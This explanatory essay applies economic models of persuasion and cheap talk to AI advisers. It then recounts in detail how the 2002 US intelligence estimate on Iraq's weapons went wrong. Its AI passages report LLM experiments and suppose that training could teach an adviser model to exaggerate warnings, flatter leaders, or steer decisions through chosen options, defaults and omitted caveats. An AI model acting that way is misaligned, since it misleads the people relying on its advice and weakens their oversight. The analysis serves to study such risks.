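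In the same model, a sensible leader checks a good adviser less because the benefit of finding out for herself is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.6, that benefit falls from 0.70 to 0.46 of her best possible gain as e rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If α also rises to 0.9, it falls to 0.19. Leaders also approve proposals more readily when they supervise many people or when a decision is urgent. On the first of these problems, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that organisations need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors.

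E measures only what the leader learns independently of the adviser. If one AI system produced all forty pages a president has read on a suspected weapons site, her E is close to zero, even if she feels well informed.

### An adviser who chooses the tests

An adviser can also steer a leader without lying, even when the leader knows exactly what the adviser is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, and its numbers apply equally well to decisions about military strikes.

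Suppose that 30 of every 100 suspected sites hold weapons, and that the leader orders a strike whenever she thinks a site is at least 50% likely to hold them. The adviser wants as many strikes as possible. He designs an assessment that flags all 30 sites with weapons and 30 of the 70 harmless ones. When the leader sees a flag, she correctly calculates that the site has a 50% chance of holding weapons, and she strikes.

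| What the leader learns, per 100 sites | Strikes | Real sites missed | Harmless sites hit | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The truth about every site | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The adviser's flags | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

She strikes 60% of the sites even though she knows that only 30% hold weapons. Yet the adviser is perfectly calibrated, meaning his stated confidence matches how often he is right. Half of the sites he rates at 50% hold weapons and none of the sites he calls harmless do, so an auditor who compared his reports with the facts would find no fault.

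The leader makes 70 correct decisions, as many as if she had ignored the adviser and never struck. With his advice, she attacks 30 harmless sites instead of missing 30 threats. The model gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although the attacks are worse for the people inside the buildings.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser designs the investigation in advance and reports the full result, and that the leader knows the design. In their example, a prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) objects that language models don't fit this description, because they write their advice after seeing the evidence and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. This objection seems right for a chatbot that writes briefings, but it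 is less convincing for software that flags sites in satellite images, since the developer can fix the alarm threshold beforehand and let others measure the results.

### Why a known bias destroys information

Without such a commitment, and when the leader can't check what the adviser says, much of the adviser's knowledge never reaches the leader. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Economists call it "cheap talk" because the adviser faces no direct penalty for anything he says.

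Suppose the severity of a threat is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser sees it. The leader wants her response to equal the severity, but the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher, and she knows about this bias. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they wanted.

She cannot correct for his bias by subtracting 0.1 from whatever he says, because he would exaggerate more to offset it. Suppose the severity is 0.4, so he wants a response of 0.5. If she takes his word for it, he says 0.5. If she subtracts 0.1, he says 0.6, and if she subtracts 0.2, he says 0.7. A precise number therefore cannot keep a stable meaning. A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an everyday example, in which an adviser who favours intervention never mentions his preference and just says that the conflict is very serious.

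The adviser can still communicate rough categories. With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly send at most two distinct messages, "low" for a severity below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The leader responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the severity is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a response of 0.4, and both responses are equally far from that. If it is any lower, "high" would produce an overreaction even by his standards and "low" gets a response closer to the one he wants, so he truthfully says "low". But he says "high" for every severity above 0.3, so the leader can't tell 0.35 from 0.95.

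With two categories, the line between them falls at 1/2 minus twice the bias. With more, each category is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven categories, and a bias of 0.04 up to four. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser cannot credibly say anything. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such categories exist, and confirmed the theorem.

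With the two categories, the leader's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice. If she let the adviser choose the response, he would always set it 0.1 too high, and her average squared error would be only 0.01. She would therefore do better to delegate the decision than to listen and then decide. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) cites a 2002 paper by the economist Wouter Dessein for the point that delegating is better when the adviser's preferences are close enough to the leader's. A rule that the leader must sign every decision would not prevent her from delegating, because she could sign whatever the adviser proposed.

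The adviser suffers too. His average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if he could prove that he was telling the truth.

### Six levers

Real advisers can influence a decision in more ways than by giving a single number or flag. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses the term "selection power" for control over which options exist, which of them reach the decision maker, and how the reasons for each are presented. The two researchers, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, argue that in regulated fields with irreversible decisions, this power is often a bigger risk than poor reasoning or wrong goals. An adviser can leave a better option off a list even when every option on it complies with the rules.

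| Lever | How it could work in a decision about a suspected weapons site |
|---|---|
| Questions raised | The briefing asks whether the site could make weapons, but not what else it could be for |
| Options listed | The president can strike tonight or next month, and inspections are not on the list |
| Order | The strike comes first, with the longest justification |
| Default | The operation goes ahead at midnight unless she stops it |
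| Confidence words | The summary turns a probability of 0.55 into "likely" |
| Omitted caveats | The summary leaves out that the main evidence came from one informant |

An adviser can influence a decision by choosing which questions to investigate, much as the prosecutor does by choosing which tests to run. Even a president who verifies every answer won't learn what nobody asked. The adviser's list of options matters most when the president knows little about the subject, because in Aghion and Tirole's model she then approves what the adviser proposes rather than risk picking something worse. Confidence words matter most when her estimate is near the threshold at which she would act. If she would attack a suspected site at a probability of 0.5, writing "likely" instead of "possible" can lead to war when her estimate is close to 0.5, but it makes little difference when her estimate is already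 0.95.

Omitted caveats fit another family of models, in which an adviser can withhold verifiable facts but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A leader who knows what the adviser must have found out can treat his silence as a bad sign, but she can't do this with a caveat she never knew existed. In 2002, some of the caveats about Iraq's weapons did not reach everyone who relied on the estimate.

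The order of the options and the choice of default often change what people choose, according to research that Park cites, though neither would affect a perfectly rational leader. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people also tend to trust messages more than they should, even when they know the sender's incentives. The economic models therefore probably understate an adviser's influence. But one of the studies of defaults that Park cites, by Johnson and Goldstein, concerned organ donation, and a president with a staff and a strong opinion may be harder to steer than a citizen filling in a form.

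An AI system can use all of these levers at once, because the same software may sort incoming reports, propose options and write the summary. Park also describes a use of AI that could weaken these levers. Managers can question an AI system about alternatives and trade-offs for as long as they like, which would be very expensive with human advisers. For example, a president could ask for five reasons not to strike and get them within a minute.

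### Checks, rivals and penalties

If the leader can easily check the advice, she regains a good deal of real authority. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the adviser's share of decisions from 81% to 45%, if he works as hard as before. A human adviser may work less, since Aghion and Tirole find that people investigate less when they expect the boss to overrule them. An AI system doesn't lose motivation in this way, so one of the main arguments for leaving an adviser alone doesn't apply to it.

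Even a leader who knows nothing about the options can sometimes demand proof. Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which one option would seriously harm her and the adviser has evidence she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful option.

Checking individual reports does not help against the adviser who chose the tests, because his reports are true. The leader has to examine the design of the tests instead, for example by running the system on 100 sites whose contents she already knows and counting how many harmless ones it flags.

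She can also raise her standard of proof. If she commits to striking only when the probability is at least 0.9, the adviser can get at most about 33 strikes per 100 sites, of which 30 hit real weapons. She then decides correctly about 97 times instead of 70. This commitment is hard to keep when a 50% warning arrives and somebody asks what happens if it is true. *Information Bargaining* (2025) supports the idea that timing matters. In its simulations with two reasoning models, the adviser's advantage came partly from moving first and partly from private information.

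A leader can also benefit from keeping the standard secret. If the leader privately requires 0.55, an adviser who aims for exactly 0.5 gets no strikes. Matthew Robertson finds a similar effect in the courtroom example, where persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how much the judge dislikes losses.

A rival adviser with an independent test could tell the 30 real sites from the 30 harmless ones that the first adviser flagged. Park cites work by Dewatripont and Tirole on why such contests help: advocates present selective evidence, but the losing side can appeal. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that an extra adviser can leave a leader worse off when disclosing verifiable information is costly, because each adviser discloses less when others might do it. A rival that runs on the same AI model may also repeat the first adviser's mistakes. Adding people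 on the leader's side does not always help either, since Aghion and Tirole find that several people who share the benefits of a decision may each leave the checking to the others.

Penalties would discourage false statements, but the leader has to find out which statements were false, and after a cancelled strike she may never do so. She also has to punish false alarms, not just missed threats. The adviser who gets 60 strikes never misses a real site, so a leader who punished only missed threats would find no fault with his advice.

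*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about the system accumulates. This suits a bank that makes thousands of loans and sees which borrowers default. A government rarely has to decide whether to bomb a weapons site, so it has few results by which to judge an adviser, and one who is right only half the time has a one in eight chance of being right three times in a row.

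### Whether an AI adviser needs preferences

The advisers in these models want something, but whether an AI system wants anything is debatable. This matters little for two of the results. The formula (1 − E) × e depends on who knows what, and α can describe any consistent gap between what a system recommends and what the leader would choose if she knew more. The 60 strikes require only an assessment with that pattern of false alarms. Engineers who trained a detector never to miss a weapons site could produce such an assessment without anyone wanting more strikes.

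In cheap talk, by contrast, the adviser's reports become less informative only if the adviser reacts to the leader's distrust. If a system always overstates threats by 0.1, even when the leader distrusts it, she can subtract 0.1 to recover the true value.

The eight language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested behaved much like that simple system. The researchers made each model the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game, told it the true number, its bias and the payoffs, and collected almost 40,000 messages in total. The models typically reported the truth plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the available information, compared with 18%, the most that theory allows for a strategic adviser. These averages exclude one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

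When the researchers told the models how many categories the theory predicts, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct one in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Neither did so unprompted, and a lack of skill does not fully explain why. But vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment, because the software that played the leader had learned to decode each model's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them. A person who did not know about the bias and took the numbers at face value would have responded 0.12 too strongly every time.

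Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the leader how biased an adviser is, and Park's experiments suggest that training can create such a bias. He gave language models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether a food plant should stop production when contamination is rising but still legal. Before its final training, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards the option that fits developers' usual values, such as safety and honesty, in 10 of the 20. After that training, it did so in 19. Park then added pressure the other way, for example by saying that the company faced bankruptcy. In cases where the model had first favoured the option that fits those values, the earlier version changed its recommendation 67% of the time and the trained version 9%. The rate was 25% for GPT-5 mini and under 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

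Many managers would welcome an adviser that won't compromise on food safety, and larger models with fuller instructions might adapt more. But the training also changed whose interests Llama put first. When Park asked it to rank the groups affected by a decision, it ranked shareholders first 69% of the time before the training and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. A manager who sees only the final ranking can't tell how much to correct for this shift.

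Training could also teach these systems to react strategically, which they otherwise seem not to do. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever leaders act on its warnings. If leaders start to discount those warnings, stronger ones will earn more reward, and the model may learn to exaggerate further even if it has no wishes of its own. Rewarding the model for answers that leaders like could instead produce an adviser that agrees with them.

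## How the Iraq weapons estimate went wrong

The advisers in the economists' models know the truth and choose how much of it to pass on. In 2002 US intelligence agencies knew little about Iraq's weapons but gave the government the impression that they knew a great deal. In their National Intelligence Estimate that October, they judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, including perhaps 500 tons of chemical agents. They judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and thought it would probably have a bomb within the decade.

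The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group then searched for the weapons. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no stocks of biological weapons either. The agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles, some of which flew farther than the UN allowed.

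Two American inquiries used the agencies' own files to trace the mistake. Staff for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed some 45,000 pages. A presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reported in March 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq concludes that the agencies could have been "less wrong" and should have been more candid about what they did not know. Both inquiries blamed thin evidence and poor analysis, and neither found that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, though others dispute that.

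### How a guess became a presumption

Iraq had fooled the agencies before. In November 1990 they thought it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. In 1995 they discovered that they had also badly underestimated its germ weapons. UN inspectors left in 1998, and after that the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these programmes.

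The WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons again. But it criticized them for letting that suspicion grow until they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons and treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When satellites could not find mobile germ laboratories, analysts assumed that Iraq had hidden them. In a memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

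A failed search should make an analyst less confident that the laboratories exist. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that they exist, and that a search would find them half the time if they did. One empty search should lower her estimate to 67%, and three independent ones should lower it to 33%. If she counts both finding something and finding nothing as support, no search can lower her estimate.

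Intelligence officers in the field started from the same assumption. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that they were instructed to look for the size and location of Iraq's arsenal, but not to find out whether it existed. Officers tended to dismiss sources who denied there were weapons as lying or uninformed. The agencies had formal methods for challenging a shared belief, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite, but did not use them.

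### The aluminium tubes

In December 2000 the agencies still thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear programme. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. They could also serve as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

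| Who | What they thought the tubes were for |
|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Centrifuges |
| The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center | Very unlikely to be rockets |
| National Security Agency and the satellite imagery agency | Centrifuges (they sided with the CIA when the agencies met) |
| Department of Energy | More likely rockets |
| The State Department's intelligence bureau | More likely rockets |
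| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors | Rockets |

The Department of Energy runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and knew the most about centrifuges. Its experts accepted that Iraq could build centrifuges from the tubes, but thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to be a sensible choice. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run.

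The rocket explanation was also easy to test. In 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of rocket tubes to the IAEA, and the new tubes had the same diameter, wall thickness and alloy. The Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001. But the Army centre's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they did not know those dimensions when they judged the new tubes to be poor rocket bodies. CIA analysts then became more confident in their view because the Army's specialists thought the rocket explanation very unlikely.

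Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications to compare with the tubes. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea on the grounds that it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The CIA asked outside contractors for a second opinion. It gave them files on 16 September, and the next day they reported that the tubes suited centrifuges and did not seem to suit rockets. The contractors had not discussed the data with any other agency. Engineers who worked on American rockets later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets, though Iraq had asked for more precision than it needed. Inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a design.

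#### Where the dissents went

The estimate included the Energy and State Departments' objections in long text boxes, and its main summary mentions that Energy thought the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear programme. But the summary also states that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence of one. That majority included the National Security Agency and the imagery agency, which collect intelligence and do not weigh all the evidence on a question. The four agencies that do were split two against two.

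The Energy Department weakened its dissent about the tubes by agreeing, based on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. That evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa, and the commission considered it flimsy. Energy's agreement left the State Department alone in rejecting the claim that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, although a reader who accepted Energy's view of the tubes no longer had the main reason to believe that claim.

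CIA briefers told senior officials about the disagreement but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". George Tenet, the CIA director and the president's chief intelligence adviser, testified that he first heard of the dispute in mid-September 2002, about a year and a half after it began.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found that Iraq's account of the tubes matched what they saw. CIA analysts responded that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors. Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the controversy in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but attributed the rocket theory to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves". He did not say that the experts included his own department's analysts and the American government's centrifuge specialists.

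### The source called Curveball

The claim about germ weapons depended almost entirely on one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and gave the United States their accounts of what he said. They refused to let American officers interview him, saying he would not speak to Americans.

Curveball said that Iraq had built mobile germ factories to evade inspectors, and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to check who he was. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that it was up to analysts to decide whether to believe him.

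CIA analysts examined his story mainly for technical plausibility. They pointed out that it was detailed, that some of the buildings he described existed, and that American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. A working design shows that Iraq could have built such a factory, but it is poor evidence that Iraq did so.

#### How one man became "multiple sources"

Analysts became more certain as they reused his claims. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced germ agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators that "we know Iraq has developed" mobile production units.

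In the October estimate, the agencies attributed the claim to multiple sources. According to the commission, they had Curveball's reports and one report each from three other people. The DIA had announced in May 2002 that one of those three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his original report, and analysts began using it again in July.

Readers of the estimate could not easily tell how weak this evidence was. They learned that the main source was a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically possible, but most people would take the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

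The president's daily briefing could produce a similar effect. It consisted of short articles with headlines. The commission read the ones on Iraq's weapons and thought that a steady series of articles on one subject looked to readers like fresh confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

#### Who doubted him

In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist working at the CIA became the only American official to meet Curveball before the war. The specialist noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Within a year the Germans were calling him "out of control", and for a time they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it believed much of his story, but that parts of his behaviour were "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

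Satellite images also contradicted his account, showing a wall across the route that he said the trucks used to enter a site. Analysts put this aside and speculated that Iraq might have built a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the images.

Around the time the agencies finished the estimate, a CIA division chief had lunch with a German official and asked to see Curveball. The official replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but added that his service would deny this in public. The division chief passed the warning on without much alarm because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence.

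One of his subordinates, a group chief, took up the matter at a meeting on 19 December. She argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that he had stopped providing information once he had permission to stay in Germany. A CIA weapons analyst argued just as strongly that he was reliable. The assistant who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and the memo he drafted the next day began with the reasons to believe Curveball. He wrote further down that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their opinion of Curveball.

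The division chief said he warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, before Powell's speech and raised the problem with Tenet by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin and Tenet said they remembered no such warnings. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations, said he had known that Curveball was hard to handle but not how much depended on him. Tenet, McLaughlin and Pavitt had all left the agency by the time the commission reported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

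The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts. It may have been a mild version, because the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it moved up the CIA. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, before most of the events he described, and had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew everything he had reported.

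### Three weeks in September

The agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, and the administration did not ask for one. Four Democratic senators, who expected a vote on war, requested it in letters between 9 and 17 September 2002. An estimate usually takes three to six months. Work on this one began by 12 September, and the officials in charge sent out a draft on the 23rd. Analysts from the different agencies discussed it for one day, the 25th, and the agency heads approved the final text on 1 October.

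To save time, the drafters copied passages from earlier papers. The section on the tubes came largely from a CIA paper that argued they were for centrifuges. The drafters also skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that the estimate contained unusually many dissents for a document meant to express a consensus.

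Several analysts blamed the rush for careless wording. The summary states "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and a CIA analyst said the words "we assess that" should have come first. A State Department analyst disagreed with the claims about Iraqi drones but never added his name to the Air Force's dissent, probably, he thought, because the process moved so fast.

Most of the analysts said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's report, agrees that haste caused none of the fundamental flaws. That seems right, since analysts had spent 18 months on the tubes and more than two years on Curveball before anyone requested the estimate.

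#### A chain that began with a truck

The committee used the word "layering" for the practice of building one judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. Its clearest example is the 500 tons of chemical agents:

1. Satellite images showed a particular type of tanker truck, which analysts regarded as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely from the trucks, they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
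3. Largely from those movements, they concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had added much of its stock in the past year.

Suppose such a chain has three steps, and each has a 70% chance of being right if the steps before it are right. The whole chain has only a 34% chance of being right, but an analyst who treats each earlier conclusion as a fact will report 70%. The agencies gave no numbers for these steps, so nobody can calculate the real figure. Readers of the estimate had no way to see that the steps were there.

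### How the doubts disappeared

The CIA released a public version of the estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), on 4 October. It had started work on it in May, after a White House meeting, and in September officials decided to use the estimate's main conclusions as the paper's summary.

| Secret summary | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess that" Iraq has begun making chemical agents again | Iraq has begun making them again |
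| "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has 100 to 500 tons | Iraq probably has "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Energy thinks the tubes are probably not part of the nuclear programme | "Some believe" the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones are probably for germ weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think the drones are probably for germ weapons |
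| Iraq could deliver germ weapons by bombs, missiles, sprayers and agents | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The secret summary, the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), also contains an admission that the public paper does not: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The White House declassified most of the summary in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints it with the missing words marked.

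The official in charge of the public paper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had cut phrases such as "we judge" for style. He did not know whether the paper would name an author, so readers might wonder who "we" were. But a similar paper from 1998 had expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Officials also left out the names of agencies that disagreed, because they feared that Iraq would learn which cover stories sounded believable. That precaution was sensible if the tubes were for centrifuges, but it hid the correct answer if they were for rockets.

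Members of Congress could read the secret version, but few seem to have done so. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The House authorised force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23, ten days after the agencies finished the estimate. Of the four senators who had asked for it, Bob Graham, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin voted against the war and Dianne Feinstein voted for it. These votes do not show that reading the dissents changed anyone's mind, because senators who asked for an estimate may already have had doubts.

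#### Powell's attempt to check

Powell tried much harder than most readers to test the advice. He spent several days at CIA headquarters going through his speech and wanted only claims with solid support. His department's analysts marked 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and his team removed or corrected 28 of them.

He then told the Security Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". Yet the speech still relied on Curveball and on the man the DIA had labelled a fabricator. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator attended two of the preparatory meetings, but did not realise that the speech used his claims. Another claim, that Iraq had hidden missiles with germ warheads in palm groves, came from a single report, although Powell attributed it to "sources".

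So the review removed claims that looked weak on paper and missed claims that only people elsewhere in the system knew were weak. A reader who wants better evidence has to know what to ask, and Powell had no reason to ask whether anyone had met the chemical engineer.

Some claims failed as soon as somebody examined them. In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome received documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. State Department analysts quickly suspected a forgery, but the CIA left the documents unexamined for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, citing the British government. The IAEA recognized the documents as fakes as soon as it received them. One dated a meeting to Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

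#### The British version

In Britain, too, Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had not made the limits of the evidence clear enough. In 2016 Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

Brian Jones, the chief WMD specialist on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, tried to tone down the claims. The Federation of American Scientists describes his memoir, *Failing Intelligence*, as an account of mostly unsuccessful attempts to put his scepticism on record. Officials told his staff that a further intelligence report supported the dossier but was too sensitive for them to see. Butler thought they should have seen it. The intelligence service withdrew the report in July 2003.

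### Did the estimate cause the war?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the agencies' conclusions were wrong but mostly reasonable, given what they knew. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors even though this did his country great harm. The most likely explanation was that he had something to hide. Jervis thought better analysts would have expressed much less certainty but would not have concluded that Iraq had no weapons.

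This is persuasive for the overall picture, and the WMD Commission partly agrees. It is less persuasive for the tubes because, as the commission points out, that question was largely technical and the important facts "were known or knowable" at the time.

If Jervis is right, the harm that better advice could have prevented came mainly from overconfidence. In that case, a more honest estimate would have changed the decision only if the president needed to be nearly certain before going to war.

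Paul Pillar doubts that the estimate affected the president's decision at all. He was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East and oversaw the public paper, a role he later said he regretted. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons, mainly to shake up the region's politics, and used intelligence to justify it. James Pfiffner, a scholar of the presidency, also thinks the decision did not depend on the estimate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, John Prados and Christopher Ames studied declassified American and British papers and found that leaders gave "no serious consideration" to any alternative to war.

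The timing supports Pillar, since the White House discussed a public paper in May and never requested the estimate that might have tested its claims. Officials also went further than their advisers. In 2008 the Senate committee concluded that several of the administration's statements about Iraq's weapons had no support in the intelligence available at the time, as Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

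But the estimate was only one way advice reached the president. When a senator complained in September 2002 that Bush had no estimate to rely on, Tenet answered, "I see the President every morning, six days a week." The daily briefings had many of the same faults as the estimate, and Curveball's claims had been reaching senior officials since the spring of 2000. Intelligence could therefore have shaped the president's beliefs long before October 2002, even if he never opened the estimate.

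The American inquiries could not settle this. The White House refused to show the Senate committee the daily briefings. The commission saw them but wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence" (quoted in SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that without such an investigation nobody could judge the commission's advice to push the agencies harder, since too much pushing by the White House might have been the problem.

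On Pillar's account, an adviser has little real authority over a leader who has already decided. The advice can still influence the people whose consent the leader needs. Bush wanted a vote in Congress and support at the UN, and a public paper full of phrases such as "we have little specific information" would have made both harder to get, though it might not have stopped the war. The evidence is too weak to show that the estimate caused the invasion, but it is reasonable to think it made the invasion easier to authorise.

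### What would change with an AI adviser

Much of what went wrong in 2002 required no deception. An official removed "we judge" because he thought it read badly. An AI system that condenses 90 pages into five and then into a paragraph also has to choose which caveats to keep, and its user may see only the paragraph. Layering could also happen if a system uses its own earlier summaries as evidence. A model trained on ten years of reports that assume Iraq has weapons may well start from the same assumption.

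Software could also prevent some of these errors. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which papers relied on which source, so they struggled to correct the papers when a source turned out to be lying. A system that linked every sentence to its origin could show that almost all the reports on mobile factories came from one man, and could flag each paper that used the fabricator. It could also attach a probability to each step of the reasoning from the tanker truck to the 500 tons. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to separate "someone claimed X" from "X", a distinction that analysts lost with Curveball.

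The CIA kept messages about Curveball's behaviour from analysts at other agencies. An AI system with access to all the files could have put those messages next to his reports, but an agency that restricts what its analysts see would probably restrict its software too. Outsiders would find an AI system's conclusions no easier to check. When the National Security Archive (2004) requested the Iraq estimate under freedom-of-information law, it received 93 pages, of which only 14 had any text.

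CIA managers were also slow to disown Curveball after the war, partly because they worried about how it would look to the agency's leadership. An AI system can reverse its assessment overnight, but the officials who bought it and vouched for it decide whether to pass on the correction, and they have their own careers to consider.

The biggest difference concerns human sources. The specialist who met Curveball noticed his English and his hangover because they met in person. He told colleagues informally, and senior officers learned of his worries only from an email on the eve of Powell's speech, almost three years later. Before that email, software that read every CIA file might have found no record of what he noticed.

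## Politicisation: advice shaped by what its users want

Politicisation means bending an assessment towards the conclusions its users or masters want. US analysts working on Iraq in the summer of 2002 could see which conclusions would help the administration, and historians and former officials still argue about whether this changed what the analysts wrote. Politicisation can also happen in language models, because developers train them partly on how much people like their answers.

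"Politicisation" is an accusation as well as a description, and the intelligence scholar Richard Betts calls it "a fighting word" (quoted in Warner (2019), *Politicization and Advantage*). Under US law since 1992, intelligence should be "independent of political considerations". But agencies exist to serve policy, so analysts have to know what leaders care about without letting it determine their conclusions.

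### From open pressure to unspoken expectation

In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, the political scientist Joshua Rovner describes two ways leaders distort intelligence. In direct politicisation, they bully analysts into giving the answer they want. In indirect politicisation, they signal which answer they would like and leave analysts to work out that they will be rewarded for agreeing and face trouble if they don't. Rovner distinguishes both from neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the parts that suit them.

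Neglecting intelligence takes less effort than politicising it, so a leader needs a reason to politicise it. In his 2011 book *Fixing the Facts*, Rovner argues that leaders do so when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and face strong opposition at home. They need to persuade other people, and secret intelligence is persuasive because outsiders cannot check it. In 2002 Daniel Pruce, who worked in the British prime minister's communications office, suggested publishing the dossier on Iraq in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that assesses intelligence for ministers, writing that this would make it "more interesting to the media".

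On this theory, there should be little political pressure on a chatbot that a minister consults in private, but much more on a government system whose findings ministers quote in parliament.

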